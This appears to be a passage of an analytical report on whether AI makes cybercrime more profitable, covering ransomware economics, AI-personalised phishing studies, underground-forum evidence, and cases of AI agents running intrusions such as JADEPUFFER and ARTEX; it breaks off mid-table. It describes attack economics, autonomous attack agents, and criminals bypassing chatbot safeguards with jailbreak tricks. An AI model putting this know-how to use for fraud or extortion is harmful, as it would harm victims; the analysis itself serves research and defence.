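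Sorting can therefore raise payments from companies that have money to spare and would be badly hurt by publication. Criminals can also learn A from it if the files include accounts or an insurance policy. But sorting can't make their promise to delete the data more believable. If d fell from 10 to 5 points, the sorted list would only bring the first company back to $500,000. Victims have had good reason to lower d since the police operation against LockBit.

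The payments in the second quarter of 2026 fit this pattern, with a record-low payment rate in data-only cases and a few very large payments by law firms with sensitive client records. Coveware does not mention AI in its account of those payments. The contents of stolen files can clearly raise the ransom, but a group can also get valuable files by choosing victims whose files are nearly all sensitive. A law firm's archive needs much less sorting than a manufacturer's. Using AI to read stolen files should help most when a company has a few damaging documents mixed in with millions of ordinary ones.

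### What evidence would show that sorting works

A direct test would compare victims who received demands based on an AI analysis of their files with similar victims of the same criminal group who did not. It would have to record the payment rate and the amount finally paid, because a group can raise its opening demand without collecting any more. Firms that negotiate for victims could collect this information, but they see too few cases to detect anything but a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the payment rate from 15% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 900 cases with AI analysis and 900 without. Detecting a doubling to 30% would take about 120 of each, and Coveware, one such firm, seems to handle only about 100 cases in total per quarter.

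No published comparison of this sort exists. Uren writes that FulcrumSec and DragonForce sometimes get paid, which shows that their methods can work but not that AI raised the payments. So far the evidence covers only criminals' use of these tools, which is weak evidence that the tools are profitable.

Criminals can profit from an improvement far too small for outsiders to detect. If sorting cost $1,000 a victim, a group in the invented example with a 15% payment rate would recover that cost by raising the rate to 15.7% or the typical payment from $200,000 to about $209,500. A group might adopt the tool on a hunch and profit, though neither it nor anyone else would see the gain in a year's figures. If the hunch were wrong, the group would lose very little. The profit model therefore predicts that this use of AI will spread even if its effect on payments is small.

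Larger effects should be easier to detect. Lyne and MacColl suggest that sorting stolen data could become a specialised service. Repeat customers for such a service would show that criminals found it worth paying for, as would confirmed sales on Leak Bazaar. In *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following "Stagnant" Few Years*, Coker (2026) reports that Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI expects AI to make ransomware attacks more profitable within a year. Security companies gain from such forecasts, but this one has a date and can be checked against ransom income. Coveware forecasts that some groups will return to encryption. If groups that already used AI to read their stolen files went back to encryption, that would be strong evidence that reading the files had not made the threat of publication profitable enough.

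## Which victims become worth attacking when costs fall

A profit-seeking criminal group would attack only victims it expects to pay more than the break-even payment. In the invented example, that payment was $73,200 when each victim took 100 hours of work, and $8,900 when AI cut those hours by 90%. Suppose victims who pay give up 1% of their annual revenue. Without AI, the group would lose money on any firm with revenue below about $7.3 million. With AI, that threshold would fall to $890,000, which would make some restaurants and dental practices worth attacking.

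Some profitable victims are still a much better use of a group's time than others. With the tool, a ten-hour attack earns the group about $26,750 on average from a firm that would pay $200,000, and $1,550 from one that would pay $20,000. A group short of people will therefore use the tool to attack more large firms, and turn to small ones only when it runs out of large ones it can get into. Small firms are more likely to attract newcomers who lack the skill or partners to attack larger ones.

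Coveware publishes the sizes of the victims it worked with in the second quarter of 2026. The share for the smallest firms is 100% minus the other shares.

| Employees | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | about 5% |
| 11–100 | 18.2% |
| 101–1,000 | 35.4% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 22.2% |
| More than 10,000 | 19.2% |

The three middle groups make up 75.8% of cases, and the median victim had 750 employees. Most companies have fewer than 100 employees, but they account for less than a quarter of the cases. The break-even rule predicts this, although Coveware's data probably include too few very small firms because they are less likely to hire a negotiator. The low median payment that Chainalysis traced in 2025 suggests that many criminals already attack smaller victims and spend much less than 100 hours on each.

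According to Coveware, employee count is a weak predictor of extortion risk but a better predictor of the type of attack. Large organisations more often face targeted attempts to trick staff into giving up their logins, while small ones are more often breached through unpatched software and compromised remote access. The Silent Ransom Group phoned employees of law firms and sent people posing as IT staff into their offices. Attacks that need this much human work are worthwhile only against victims who might pay millions.

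### Why most insecure people are never attacked

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) asked why so few people come to harm online. About two billion people used the internet at the time, and most ignored most of the security advice they received. Yet estimates suggested that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year.

Security experts often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. That is true for someone whom a determined attacker has singled out. But a criminal who attacks a million people has to make a profit on the average person. In slightly simplified notation, the criminal's expected profit is

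(1 − b) × [p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ] − C(N)

Here N is the number of people attacked, p is each person's chance of falling for the attack, and G is what the criminal gains from each person who does. C(N) is the cost of attacking them all, and b is the chance that a bank or other service stops the theft. A person with a terrible password is safe if too few others share the weakness for the criminal to recover the cost of trying everyone.

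Florêncio and Herley give the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. Suppose 1 person in 100 does so, the bank stops nine thefts in ten, and a successful theft brings in $1,000. An attempt on one person then brings in $1 on average. If finding the dog's name takes ten minutes, it costs about $17 at the $100 an hour used earlier for an attacker's time. The thief would lose money even though thousands of people were vulnerable.

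AI could reverse this result. The tool in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* researched a person and wrote them an email for about four cents. If finding the dog's name cost the same, the thief would make 96 cents a person, or $960,000 from a million people.

The thief would then have to move the money. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that banks can reverse most transfers. Thieves therefore use money mules, people who receive stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can handle one or two transfers before the transfers start to bounce, so 1,000 thefts would take at least 500 mules. Herley concludes that recruiting mules limits the income from stolen passwords, which would explain why criminals sell them for a tiny fraction of what the accounts hold. Using AI to collect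 passwords more cheaply would not remove this limit. Criminals don't need mules if they ask victims to send cryptocurrency, but then they have to persuade the victims to send it.

Herley also distinguishes scalable attacks, whose total cost barely rises with the number of victims, from attacks whose cost rises in proportion to it. Mass phishing is scalable. Herley put phishing tailored to one person and scams that need a long conversation in the other group. The cost of AI-tailored emails still rises in proportion to their number, but when each one costs a few cents, the distinction matters much less.

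### The cost of talking to people who will not pay

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, applies similar reasoning to the well-known scam emails that promise a share of a fortune held in West Africa. The scammer eventually asks those who reply to send money. In one online collection of these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria, although many people now associate the country with scams.

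Sending the emails costs almost nothing. The expensive part starts when people reply, because the scammer has to correspond with them and most will back out before paying. If the scammer talks to everyone who replies, the scam makes a profit only when

d > C / (G + C)

where d is the share of those people who would pay, C is the cost of a conversation, and G is the profit from someone who pays. If 1% would pay, G must be more than 99 times C.

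Suppose each conversation costs a scammer $20 and each victim who pays sends $2,020. A believable email brings 1,000 replies, including two from people who will pay. An absurd email brings 20 replies, including one from a person who will pay.

| | Believable email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 20 |
| People who pay | 2 | 1 |
| Profit if a human handles the replies ($20 each) | −$15,960 | $1,620 |
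| Profit if an AI handles the replies ($0.10 each) | $3,940 | $2,018 |

Although the absurd email loses half of the victims, the human scammer does better with it because it puts off people who would have wasted the scammer's time. With AI, the believable email earns more. Even if the AI persuaded only one of the two victims, that email would still bring in $1,920. As AI takes over the conversations, scam messages are therefore likely to become more believable and scammers to pursue people they once tried to put off.

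Herley's full model also lets the scammer choose targets. Suppose 100 people on a list of a million would pay if pursued, and the scammer ranks a person who would pay above one who would not 90% of the time. If human conversations cost $20 each, the scammer does best by pursuing about 5 of the 100 and about 280 others, for a profit of a little over $4,000. At $0.10 each, the best plan is to pursue about 90 of the 100 and 300,000 others, for a profit of about $150,000. The scammer then has about 18 times as many victims but bothers about a thousand times as many people.

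Herley suggested that defenders could pose as plausible victims who never pay, as some volunteers already do for fun. About 81 of these fake victims would wipe out the human scammer's $1,620 profit from the absurd email, but it would take 39,400 to wipe out the AI scammer's $3,940. Defenders could use AI to play the victims too, but if each conversation cost each side $0.10, defenders would spend as much as the scammer lost.

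Assuming that a conversation costs $20 probably overstates the effect of AI on scammers in poor countries. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability* uses an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, which puts a 20-minute conversation at $1.82. At that cost, the believable email would make about $2,200 without AI. AI should change scams most where each victim takes many hours of work, or where the scam needs skills that low-paid workers lack, such as fluent English.

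### Extortion of small firms

Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, built a prototype in which a language model carries out the attack on a victim's machine, from finding sensitive files to writing the ransom note. One run cost about $0.70 at GPT-5's prices, and would cost almost nothing with a small open-weight model. They conclude that criminals could profitably extort victims who were previously too small to be worth attacking.

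The prototype's models found 63% to 69% of the sensitive files that the researchers had planted. The prototype started on a machine the attacker already controlled and did not spread to others. It did not try to evade security software, and the test ended before negotiation and payment. The $0.70 therefore covers only part of an attack, and the parts left out still take human time.

In the invented example, each hour of human work adds about $714 to the break-even payment, while $0.70 of computing adds $5. If software like the prototype took over half of the 100 hours, the break-even payment would fall from $73,200 to about $37,500, and most small firms would still not be worth attacking. To lower the break-even payment to $8,900, the group would also have to automate most of the bargaining and the help that paying victims need to recover their files.

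Attackers incur some costs with each payment, whatever its size. Suppose collecting a ransom, laundering it and supporting the victim costs at least $2,000 each time. Even with the tool that cuts labour by 90%, the break-even payment would then be $11,800 instead of $8,900. The risk of arrest would raise it further. Small firms can't pay more to cover these costs.

CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime*, from January 2026, predicts that criminals will attack more small businesses and ordinary people as costs fall. It mentions a criminal who used Anthropic's model Claude to find a church's donor records for an extortion scheme. The church is a real example of a small victim, but CivAI doesn't indicate that it paid. The paper also cites a survey in which 60% of small businesses called cyberattacks their biggest threat, but the survey measures worry rather than attacks.

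Coveware's data moved in the opposite direction in the second quarter of 2026. The median victim was 50% larger than in the first quarter, and organisations with more than 10,000 employees made up a larger share of cases. This is weak evidence against the prediction because it covers one quarter and a small number of cases. Attacks on small firms could also grow without appearing in Coveware's data, since a firm facing a $10,000 demand has little reason to hire a negotiator.

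### Attacks on little-used software

Like Carlini and colleagues, Zhuo and colleagues expect cheap exploits to make obscure programs worth attacking.

If the criminal in the earlier cryptomining example can reach one user in ten, a $300,000 exploit pays for itself only if the program has at least 150,000 users, while a $1,000 exploit needs 500. In the invented extortion example, a successful break-in at a company was worth $18,000 after labour, so one would more than cover a $1,000 exploit. A program that only a few dozen companies use could therefore be worth attacking.

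Obscure software also protects its users because a criminal has to look for victims separately in each program's small pool of users. Herley gives an example in which 1% of the population is vulnerable and a victim brings in nine times the cost of an attempt. A criminal with one attack that works on all the vulnerable people should go after 34% of them. If the same people are divided among 20 separate attacks, the figure is only about 2%. If AI made each attempt 200 times cheaper, the same formula gives about 80% even with 20 separate attacks, so variety in software would protect people much less.

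Criminals have not clearly moved in this direction yet. VulnCheck has recorded them exploiting few of the flaws that AI helped discover, although attacks on obscure programs are probably the least likely to be recorded.

Extortion groups already have more access than they can use, so they have little reason to be the first to attack obscure software. It should instead attract criminals who can make money from a break-in without human work, and groups looking for a way into one particular rich company. Zhuo and colleagues warn that barely maintained components could give attackers a route into more valuable systems. Even a company with strong defences could be exposed by a minor program it has forgotten about.

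### Personalised phishing

The 2024 study with the four-cent tool sent phishing emails to 101 people, recruited mainly through universities. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for one tailored by human experts, and 54% for one that AI had researched and written. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiment and results in a journal, so it doesn't count as a replication.

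A much larger test gave lower numbers. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested about 7,700 people during a university's phishing awareness training. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for AI-personalised emails and 24.2% for human-personalised emails. The AI emails cost about three cents each.

Heiding's participants had volunteered for a study and expected marketing emails, which probably made them more willing to click, and each group had only about 25 people. Czybik and colleagues' study is the better guide to how many people click on unexpected emails, but they used open models on their own machines and did not try to optimise the emails, so a determined criminal might do better. Both studies found that AI-personalised emails beat a generic email by a wide margin, but they disagree on whether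 they match those written by a skilled human.

AI is more profitable than a human even at a much lower click rate. The next table combines Czybik's click rates with the economic assumptions in Heiding's 2024 study, in which 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful fraud and each fraud brings in $136. Sending an email costs one cent. A human takes 30 minutes to research and write each tailored email and is paid the Russian wage.

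| Per 1,000 emails | Clicks | Income | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 39 | $125 | $10 | $115 |
| Personalised by AI | 100 | $320 | $40 | $280 |
| Personalised by a human | 242 | $773 | $2,745 | −$1,972 |

The 2.35% payment rate is a guess borrowed from ordinary marketing, but the ranking doesn't depend much on it. AI personalisation is more profitable than generic email if more than about 0.4% of clicks lead to a payment. Human personalisation makes a profit only if more than 8.3% do, which is higher than any rate Heiding and colleagues considered. The profit model therefore supports a fairly firm forecast that criminals will adopt AI personalisation for fraud against ordinary people.

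The income is modest, though. A criminal would need to send almost 180,000 personalised emails to make $50,000, but Czybik and colleagues found public information on only 3,310 of their 7,700 recipients. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation also leaves out the work of turning a click into money. A click brings in $3.20 on average, so the scam loses money if a worker on the Russian wage spends more than about 35 minutes following up each click.

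An employee's click on a phishing email can be worth far more if it gives an extortion group access to the company. In the second quarter of 2026, attackers again got into Coveware's clients most often by phishing or otherwise tricking staff. But lack of access rarely limits these groups, so cheaper emails may add little to their income.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cautions that better writing doesn't guarantee a convincing message. Participants knew they were judging simulated phishing emails and said what they would do with each link, so the results can't replace click rates from people who didn't know they were being tested.

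### Scam calls

The evidence on AI phone scams is thinner. *ScamAgents* (2025) tested whether AI models could complete a scam conversation without refusing or breaking down. The best of three models completed all four steps in 74 of 100 runs. The victims were simulated, so the result gives little idea of how many real people would pay.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes a more realistic experiment in which Figueiredo and colleagues connected a language model to a synthetic voice and a phone line. In controlled tests, their system got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates. The paper adds that such studies mostly do not establish how people judge whether the voice is real.

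If the results hold up outside the laboratory, phone fraud is a good candidate for the change in Herley's model, because a person can handle only one call at a time while an AI can make thousands at once. The Silent Ransom Group now needs victims who pay enough to justify skilled human callers, but AI calls could make its methods profitable against smaller companies.

### Competition and AI filters

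Scams and phishing become less profitable as more criminals use the same tools. In the list of a million people, one AI scammer made a profit of about $150,000 by pursuing 90 people who would pay and 300,000 who would not. If ten scammers did the same and each victim paid only once, each scammer would get nine victims on average, worth about $18,000, but would spend about $30,000 on conversations. Some would have to give up or choose their targets more carefully.

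Cheap attacks have earned little before. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million. Sending spam was so easy that the number of messages was a poor guide to profit.

Defenders can also use AI to read incoming messages. In Heiding's 2024 study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. If a filter blocked that share, the 1,000 AI-personalised emails in the table above would bring in about $9 instead of $320, which is less than the $40 they cost. But the model flagged only 81% of the most ordinary type of phishing email, and at that rate the criminal would still make a profit of about $20. A filter has to block at least 87.5% to make these emails unprofitable.

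The study's false alarm rate is less certain. The model flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as 15%, which is too high for any company to use the filter. Criminals can also test messages on the same models before sending them, which Heiding and colleagues did not try. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of Czybik's team work, recommends assuming that personalised phishing will compromise some accounts and limiting the damage an attacker can do with one.

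### How much fraud is due to AI

Official counts of fraud can't easily separate the effect of AI from other causes. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 115,000 phishing reports in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023, according to the 2024 phishing study. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so it could have affected only the last year of that rise. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025. Neither count shows whether AI wrote the messages, and victims usually can't tell.

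CivAI cites a survey in which 85% of cybersecurity professionals blamed generative AI for the recent growth in attacks. These professionals see many attacks, but they also have trouble telling whether a person or an AI wrote a message, and some of them sell protection against AI.

Under the profit model, if AI is making new victims worth pursuing, more people should lose money but the typical loss should fall, because criminals would be going after people with less to take. More people should also report long conversations with scammers that ended without a payment. If AI only helps existing scammers write faster, attempts should rise with little change in who loses money or how much. Police forces could check which is happening if they recorded the size of each loss and the length of the contact, including cases in which the target lost nothing.

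## What criminals have adopted so far

A claim that criminals "use AI" can refer to four different things, and news reports often run them together.

| What criminals do | Example | What it suggests about profit |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about AI | Forum members ask for free access to a hacking chatbot | Very little |
| Use AI for office work | A ransomware member asks ChatGPT to fix faulty code | A small saving of time, as in ordinary companies |
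| Let AI carry out a step of an attack | An agent works its way through a victim's network | More income, if that step was a bottleneck |
| Commit a crime that needed AI | A group attacks more victims than its members could handle by hand | More income, or victims who were not worth attacking before |

Until the end of 2025, most of the evidence showed criminals talking about AI or using it for office work. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes attackers becoming more productive in the last quarter of 2025 by using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malicious software. In May, the group still found that attackers mostly used language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. Almost all the cases in which AI carried out a large part of an attack date from 2026.

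### What criminals wrote on forums

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Hughes and colleagues searched them for AI-related words and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

Software that groups texts by meaning sorted the threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. Those 11 topics together never had more than 100 threads a month. The true number is probably higher, because the software assigned no topic to 43.7% of threads on six boards devoted to AI. If it missed the same share elsewhere, the peak would be nearer 180 a month. The whole collection grew by about 2,600 threads a month, but many of those had little to do with AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt".

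Hughes and colleagues then read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 600 at random, half of those evenly across topics, and used a small language model to pick 2,603 others that were likely to concern coding or hacking with AI. The model's selection left out uses of AI that were far more common in the random samples, so on its own it should have exaggerated AI's importance to hackers. Yet the researchers found little sign of uplift even in those threads.

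Criminals had adopted AI mainly in businesses that were already automated and earned very little per unit. They used it to make social-media bots look more human, to run some romance scams, and to fill spam websites, which earn advertising money by ranking high in search results. One forum guide explained how to produce e-books with ChatGPT, and such schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. Someone who made $300 in 20 hours would earn $15 an hour. That is nearly three times the average Russian wage assumed earlier for scammers, but far below the $100 an hour a skilled attacker might expect. People with few better options therefore had the most reason to adopt these schemes.

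Beginners who wanted to hack got little help from chatbots. Many asked for free access to products such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as having no safety limits. But users reported that the code didn't work without a lot of expert guidance, and the apparent developers of one such product admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick. Beginners did better with ready-made scripts, which circulate cheaply or for free. Experienced programmers saved time with AI, mostly on ordinary coding. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software flaw, and no trade in AI agents for laundering money or running criminal services.

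AI companies' safeguards seem to have contributed to this. From late 2024, forum members complained that tricks for bypassing the limits on mainstream models rarely worked for more than a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to stop many criminals from working at scale, even though a determined person can get past them. They suggest using black-market prices to measure how well safeguards work. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture of a real woman, and a falling price would indicate that safeguards were weakening.

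A decline in the number of threads about a method can mean that it worked or that it failed. Discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues think may reflect success, since people stop asking for advice once a method works. Discussion of chatbots sold for hacking also declined from early 2024, after the products had disappointed their users. The researchers could tell the two declines apart only by reading the threads.

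### Stand-Alone Complex and Vibercrime

Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures, which mark the upper and lower limits of how much AI might change cybercrime. In the upper one, which they call the "Stand-Alone Complex" after the Japanese animated series *Ghost in the Shell*, one person buys a package of AI agents that does most of the work of a criminal gang. Fewer specialists would share each ransom than now, but people would still have to maintain the packages, and rival packages would compete for the same victims.

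In the lower scenario, "Vibercrime", criminals use coding assistants as other programmers do. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it. Skilled criminals get somewhat more done, and newcomers flood the market with poor software that they don't understand, but criminals still make money in the same ways.

In the invented example, a gang in a box would raise profit much more than vibercrime would. Suppose its owner keeps 90% of each payment, because only laundering still costs money, and spends 10 hours on each victim instead of 100. Profit on 1,000 attempts would rise from $305,000 to $645,000, and the break-even payment would fall from $73,200 to about $6,900. The 20 victims would take 200 hours, which one person could manage in five weeks. Vibercrime is closer to a cut in fixed costs, and halving those raised profit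 only to $330,000.

Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found small signs of both scenarios, but thought that even "Vibercrime" might overstate the change. Their advice to governments and companies was "don't panic". They also raised the possibility that AI could put programmers out of work and push some of them into crime, which could happen even if criminals didn't use AI. Recruiting these programmers would ease a criminal group's shortage of skilled people, as an AI agent would.

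### What the forum study could not see

The study covers forums that anyone can join. Established ransomware groups recruit and talk in private, and some communities have moved to services such as Telegram and Discord. The researchers saw few signs of AI in large-scale commercial fraud, but they think operations that are more professional may be using it out of sight.

They reply that a useful criminal tool normally leads to a trade in copies, guides and support, and that some of this trade would have reached the forums. This is a good argument about tools that criminals sell to strangers, but it is weaker for a group like FulcrumSec, which seems to have used AI on data it had stolen itself and had no reason to advertise the method.

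The sample's end date is a bigger limitation for a forecaster, because it precedes the stronger models of 2026 and the July 2026 release of ARTEX, a free AI agent framework that attackers were using by August. Hughes and colleagues accept that an important innovation could appear in 2026. Their results are a good baseline for comparison with that year's cases.

### The first criminal zero-day built with AI

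In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Prominent criminals had planned together to carry out a mass attack on users of a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google's analysts had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model, because the code was laid out like a textbook example and included a severity rating that the model had apparently made up. They did not think the model was Google's Gemini.

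The flaw let someone with a valid password get past a second login check. Criminals have large stocks of stolen passwords, and such checks make many of them useless. Bypassing the check could make those passwords usable, which may explain why these criminals wanted a new flaw even though access in general is plentiful.

Google worked with the software's maker to disclose the flaw, and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. The case shows that criminals could build such an exploit and meant to use it, but it is not evidence of adoption. Nobody knows what the campaign would have earned.

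Google's September report included an attack that did go ahead. Morris reports in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that someone who probably wanted money broke into a cloud computing account and used an AI coding chatbot to build and run a mass password-theft campaign in less than six hours. The campaign was fast, but criminals already have plenty of stolen passwords. In the profit equation, a campaign like this would lower the cost of attempts, which was a tiny part of what the example group spent on each victim.

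Google found better evidence of regular use in the market for AI access. Its May report described middlemen who sell anonymous access to premium models, and attackers who repeatedly create accounts to exploit free trials. Hughes and colleagues had also seen an active trade in chatbot accounts, partly because forum members kept reaching their usage limits. People who pay for AI access, or go to this much trouble to get it, are probably using it, though perhaps only for routine office work.

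### JADEPUFFER, the attack that could not deliver a key

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig announced what it called the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had run from end to end. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent got in through a known flaw, stole login details, moved to a production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration items and left a ransom note. When a login failed, the agent diagnosed the problem in 31 seconds. Sysdig named the operation JADEPUFFER and said nobody was directing it at the keyboard.

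The agent never saved the decryption key. The victim could not have recovered its data by paying, and the attacker had nothing to sell.

"End to end" here means from reconnaissance to encryption. The agent did most of the technical work a human attacker does, but the operation failed to obtain a ransom. A person still had to set up the agent, and would have had to collect and launder any payment.

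An extortionist might still trick one victim into paying for a key that doesn't exist, but the trick would be hard to repeat because companies that handle ransom cases share what they learn and soon advise clients not to pay. In the invented example, a group that cuts labour by 90% still needs about one victim in 140 to pay, and a reputation for losing keys could push the payment rate below that. The fault that loses keys might be easy to fix, so JADEPUFFER is weak evidence about what later agents will earn. Sysdig also sells protection against attacks and benefits from being first to describe a new kind.

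### The 3AM attack on British schools

A more ordinary case became public in November. *3AM Hits European Schools*, by Baciu of the security company Bitdefender, describes how an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a group of UK schools and then reached others through connections between their networks. The dated activity took place in September. Bitdefender had not investigated a case of this kind before.

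Bitdefender thinks a person and an AI agent shared the work, mainly because of the timing. When a command failed, the attacker tried again after 40 to 101 seconds, whether the new command changed a single detail or was a complete rewrite. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes, which suggests that a person was reading the results and deciding what to do next. The commands also contained mistakes typical of a model working from memory.

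The investigators inferred this from behaviour. They never saw the attacker's machine, so they don't know which model was used, or whether someone was just copying text in and out of a chatbot. Baciu acknowledges these limits, which makes the account more credible than a claim of full automation would be.

The agent apparently saved labour after the break-in, and in the invented example that change lowered the break-even payment most. The measurable saving was small. Bitdefender timed nine retries, and if a person had needed ten minutes for each, the agent saved about 80 minutes. At $100 an hour, that is worth roughly $130, compared with the $10,000 of labour in the example. An agent that worked this way throughout an attack would save much more.

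Nothing else about the attack was new. It relied almost entirely on tools already installed on the schools' computers. In an earlier Bitdefender analysis of about 700,000 security incidents, 84% of the high-severity attacks used such tools. Criminals whose methods already work this well have little reason to pay for new ones, but they may use AI to help with the tedious parts.

### ARTEX and the move to regular use

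The best evidence of adoption in 2026 concerns ARTEX, a free, open-source framework that uses a language model to test a network's defences, from reconnaissance through to copying data. Its developer released it in July for authorised testing, according to the FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026). The FBI says that attackers have used it since at least August, and that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

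In one campaign, attackers who wanted money stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, but the FBI's alert gives no figure for what they earned from the data. Other attackers compromised customers of a backup service. According to the alert, this enabled access to more than 2,250 further organisations, but a later version of the text, in the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only attempted sign-ins. The value of that campaign could depend heavily on how many of those attempts succeeded.

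The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, saying that criminals had abused it. The FBI found that copies and a commercial version kept it available, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026). In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet. A later count, in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), found 8,427 panels that had been visible at some point between June and late November, 90% of them first seen after the withdrawal. Neither figure counts attacks, and some of the panels belong to researchers and authorised testers. According to the same summary, the FBI gives no number of incidents, and people still choose the targets and supervise the agents.

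On the panels that attackers controlled, the most common models were DeepSeek's cheap Flash versions. The FBI attributes this to their mix of ability, low price and few visible safeguards. The profit model would predict that choice, since a cheap model could also deliver most of the available performance in the tests on smart contracts. The choice also limits the good news from the Cambridge study, because safeguards on mainstream American models still raise costs for people who want to use them but don't affect attackers who pick other models.

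Google's November report gives a similar picture of several such frameworks. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the groups experimenting with them included criminals seeking money and suspected state spies. The frameworks exploit weaknesses that defenders already know about. They are fast but leave many traces, which makes them easier to catch, as Britain's NCSC also found.

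The report's most advanced case was a system that studied newly published software fixes, worked out the flaws they repaired and attacked websites without any human help. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google inferred the operators' language from Russian comments in their files. The stolen data pointed to French media, entertainment and education sites. Google named no group or state, and because the motive is unknown, the case can't count as criminal adoption. One comment referred to the system as a "pilot". The operators also had a tool for removing rival attackers' access to the same machines, which suggests that they were already competing for victims.

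Sysdig's case and Google's have both been presented as the first fully automated attack. In Sysdig's case, JADEPUFFER's agent used a flaw that was already public, while the operators in Google's case had their system find the flaw as well.

On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language used for websites, fixed two flaws, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Counting published exploits would therefore greatly exaggerate the number that criminals can use.

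### Would these attacks have happened anyway?

People could have carried out every attack described here without AI, though more slowly and at greater expense. Human hackers also find flaws, steal passwords and move between school networks. The closest to an exception may be FulcrumSec's analysis of a stolen database. GuidePoint thought the analysis was too complex to do by hand in the time available, but a larger group with a data specialist might have managed it.

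A profit model depends on whether an attack would have been worth the trouble without AI. Suppose a group has enough people to handle 20 victims a month, and AI agents let it handle 25. Five of those attacks needed AI, but nobody could tell which five because they all look alike. Investigators who examine one case at a time would miss this kind of uplift, which would appear only in aggregate figures such as victims per group member.

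Victim totals are also hard to interpret. The number of victims that criminals claimed rose by 50% in 2025, although Hughes and colleagues found little serious use of AI on the forums that year. Something other than AI was already driving the count up, so a further rise in 2026 would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

The evidence about beginners has changed more clearly. The FBI says that ARTEX enables people with minimal technical expertise to run complex attacks on many targets at once. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that Google similarly sees criminals and states using AI to automate and scale their attacks. Hughes and colleagues found the opposite for chatbots up to December 2025. Both can be right, because a chatbot gives beginners instructions that they still have to carry out and correct, while a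 framework does the work itself. Beginners on the forums also preferred ready-made scripts, and ARTEX is closer to a script than to a tutor. However, the FBI's statement describes what ARTEX makes possible, and a survey of its users would be better evidence of who uses it.

### The claim that AI is linked to 84% of ransomware attacks

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported a much higher figure. It comes from the *2026 Ransomware Risk Report*, a survey in which 84% of victims said criminals had used AI in the ransomware attacks against them.

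The headline presents a share of victims as a share of attacks, and the two can differ widely. A company that suffered three attacks would count towards the 84% even if AI played a part in only one of them. If every victim had faced three attacks, a 46% chance of AI involvement in each, independent of the others, would be enough to produce the 84%.

These counts came from victims, who rarely have the evidence to know whether an attacker used AI. They see a convincing email, a ransom note and locked files. Bitdefender's investigators had a record of the attacker's commands, timed to the second, and still called their conclusion about the 3AM ransomware an interpretation. Publicity about AI also makes it easy to blame for a successful attack, and blaming it may be less embarrassing than admitting that a server was unpatched.

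The meaning of the 84% figure depends on what respondents counted as use. If a suspiciously fluent email was enough, the figure could be roughly right, since many criminals do use language models for writing, but it would then measure routine work. It can't mean that AI agents ran most of the attacks. Three weeks later, Bitdefender described its first investigation of a ransomware attack that a person and an agent seemed to have carried out together. Bitdefender has analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents, so if agents had run anything like 84% of attacks, it would have found one long before.

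In the same survey, 44% of victims said that attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems. Because this figure covers attacks on AI systems, it doesn't show whether the criminals used AI themselves.

### Did criminals turn to AI because fewer victims paid?

If criminals are satisficers, who look for new methods only when their income disappoints them, AI adoption should have risen after payment rates fell. If they are maximisers, it should have risen when better or cheaper tools came out. The table shows the two records side by side.

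| Period | Share of victims who paid | Criminals' use of AI |
|---|---|---|
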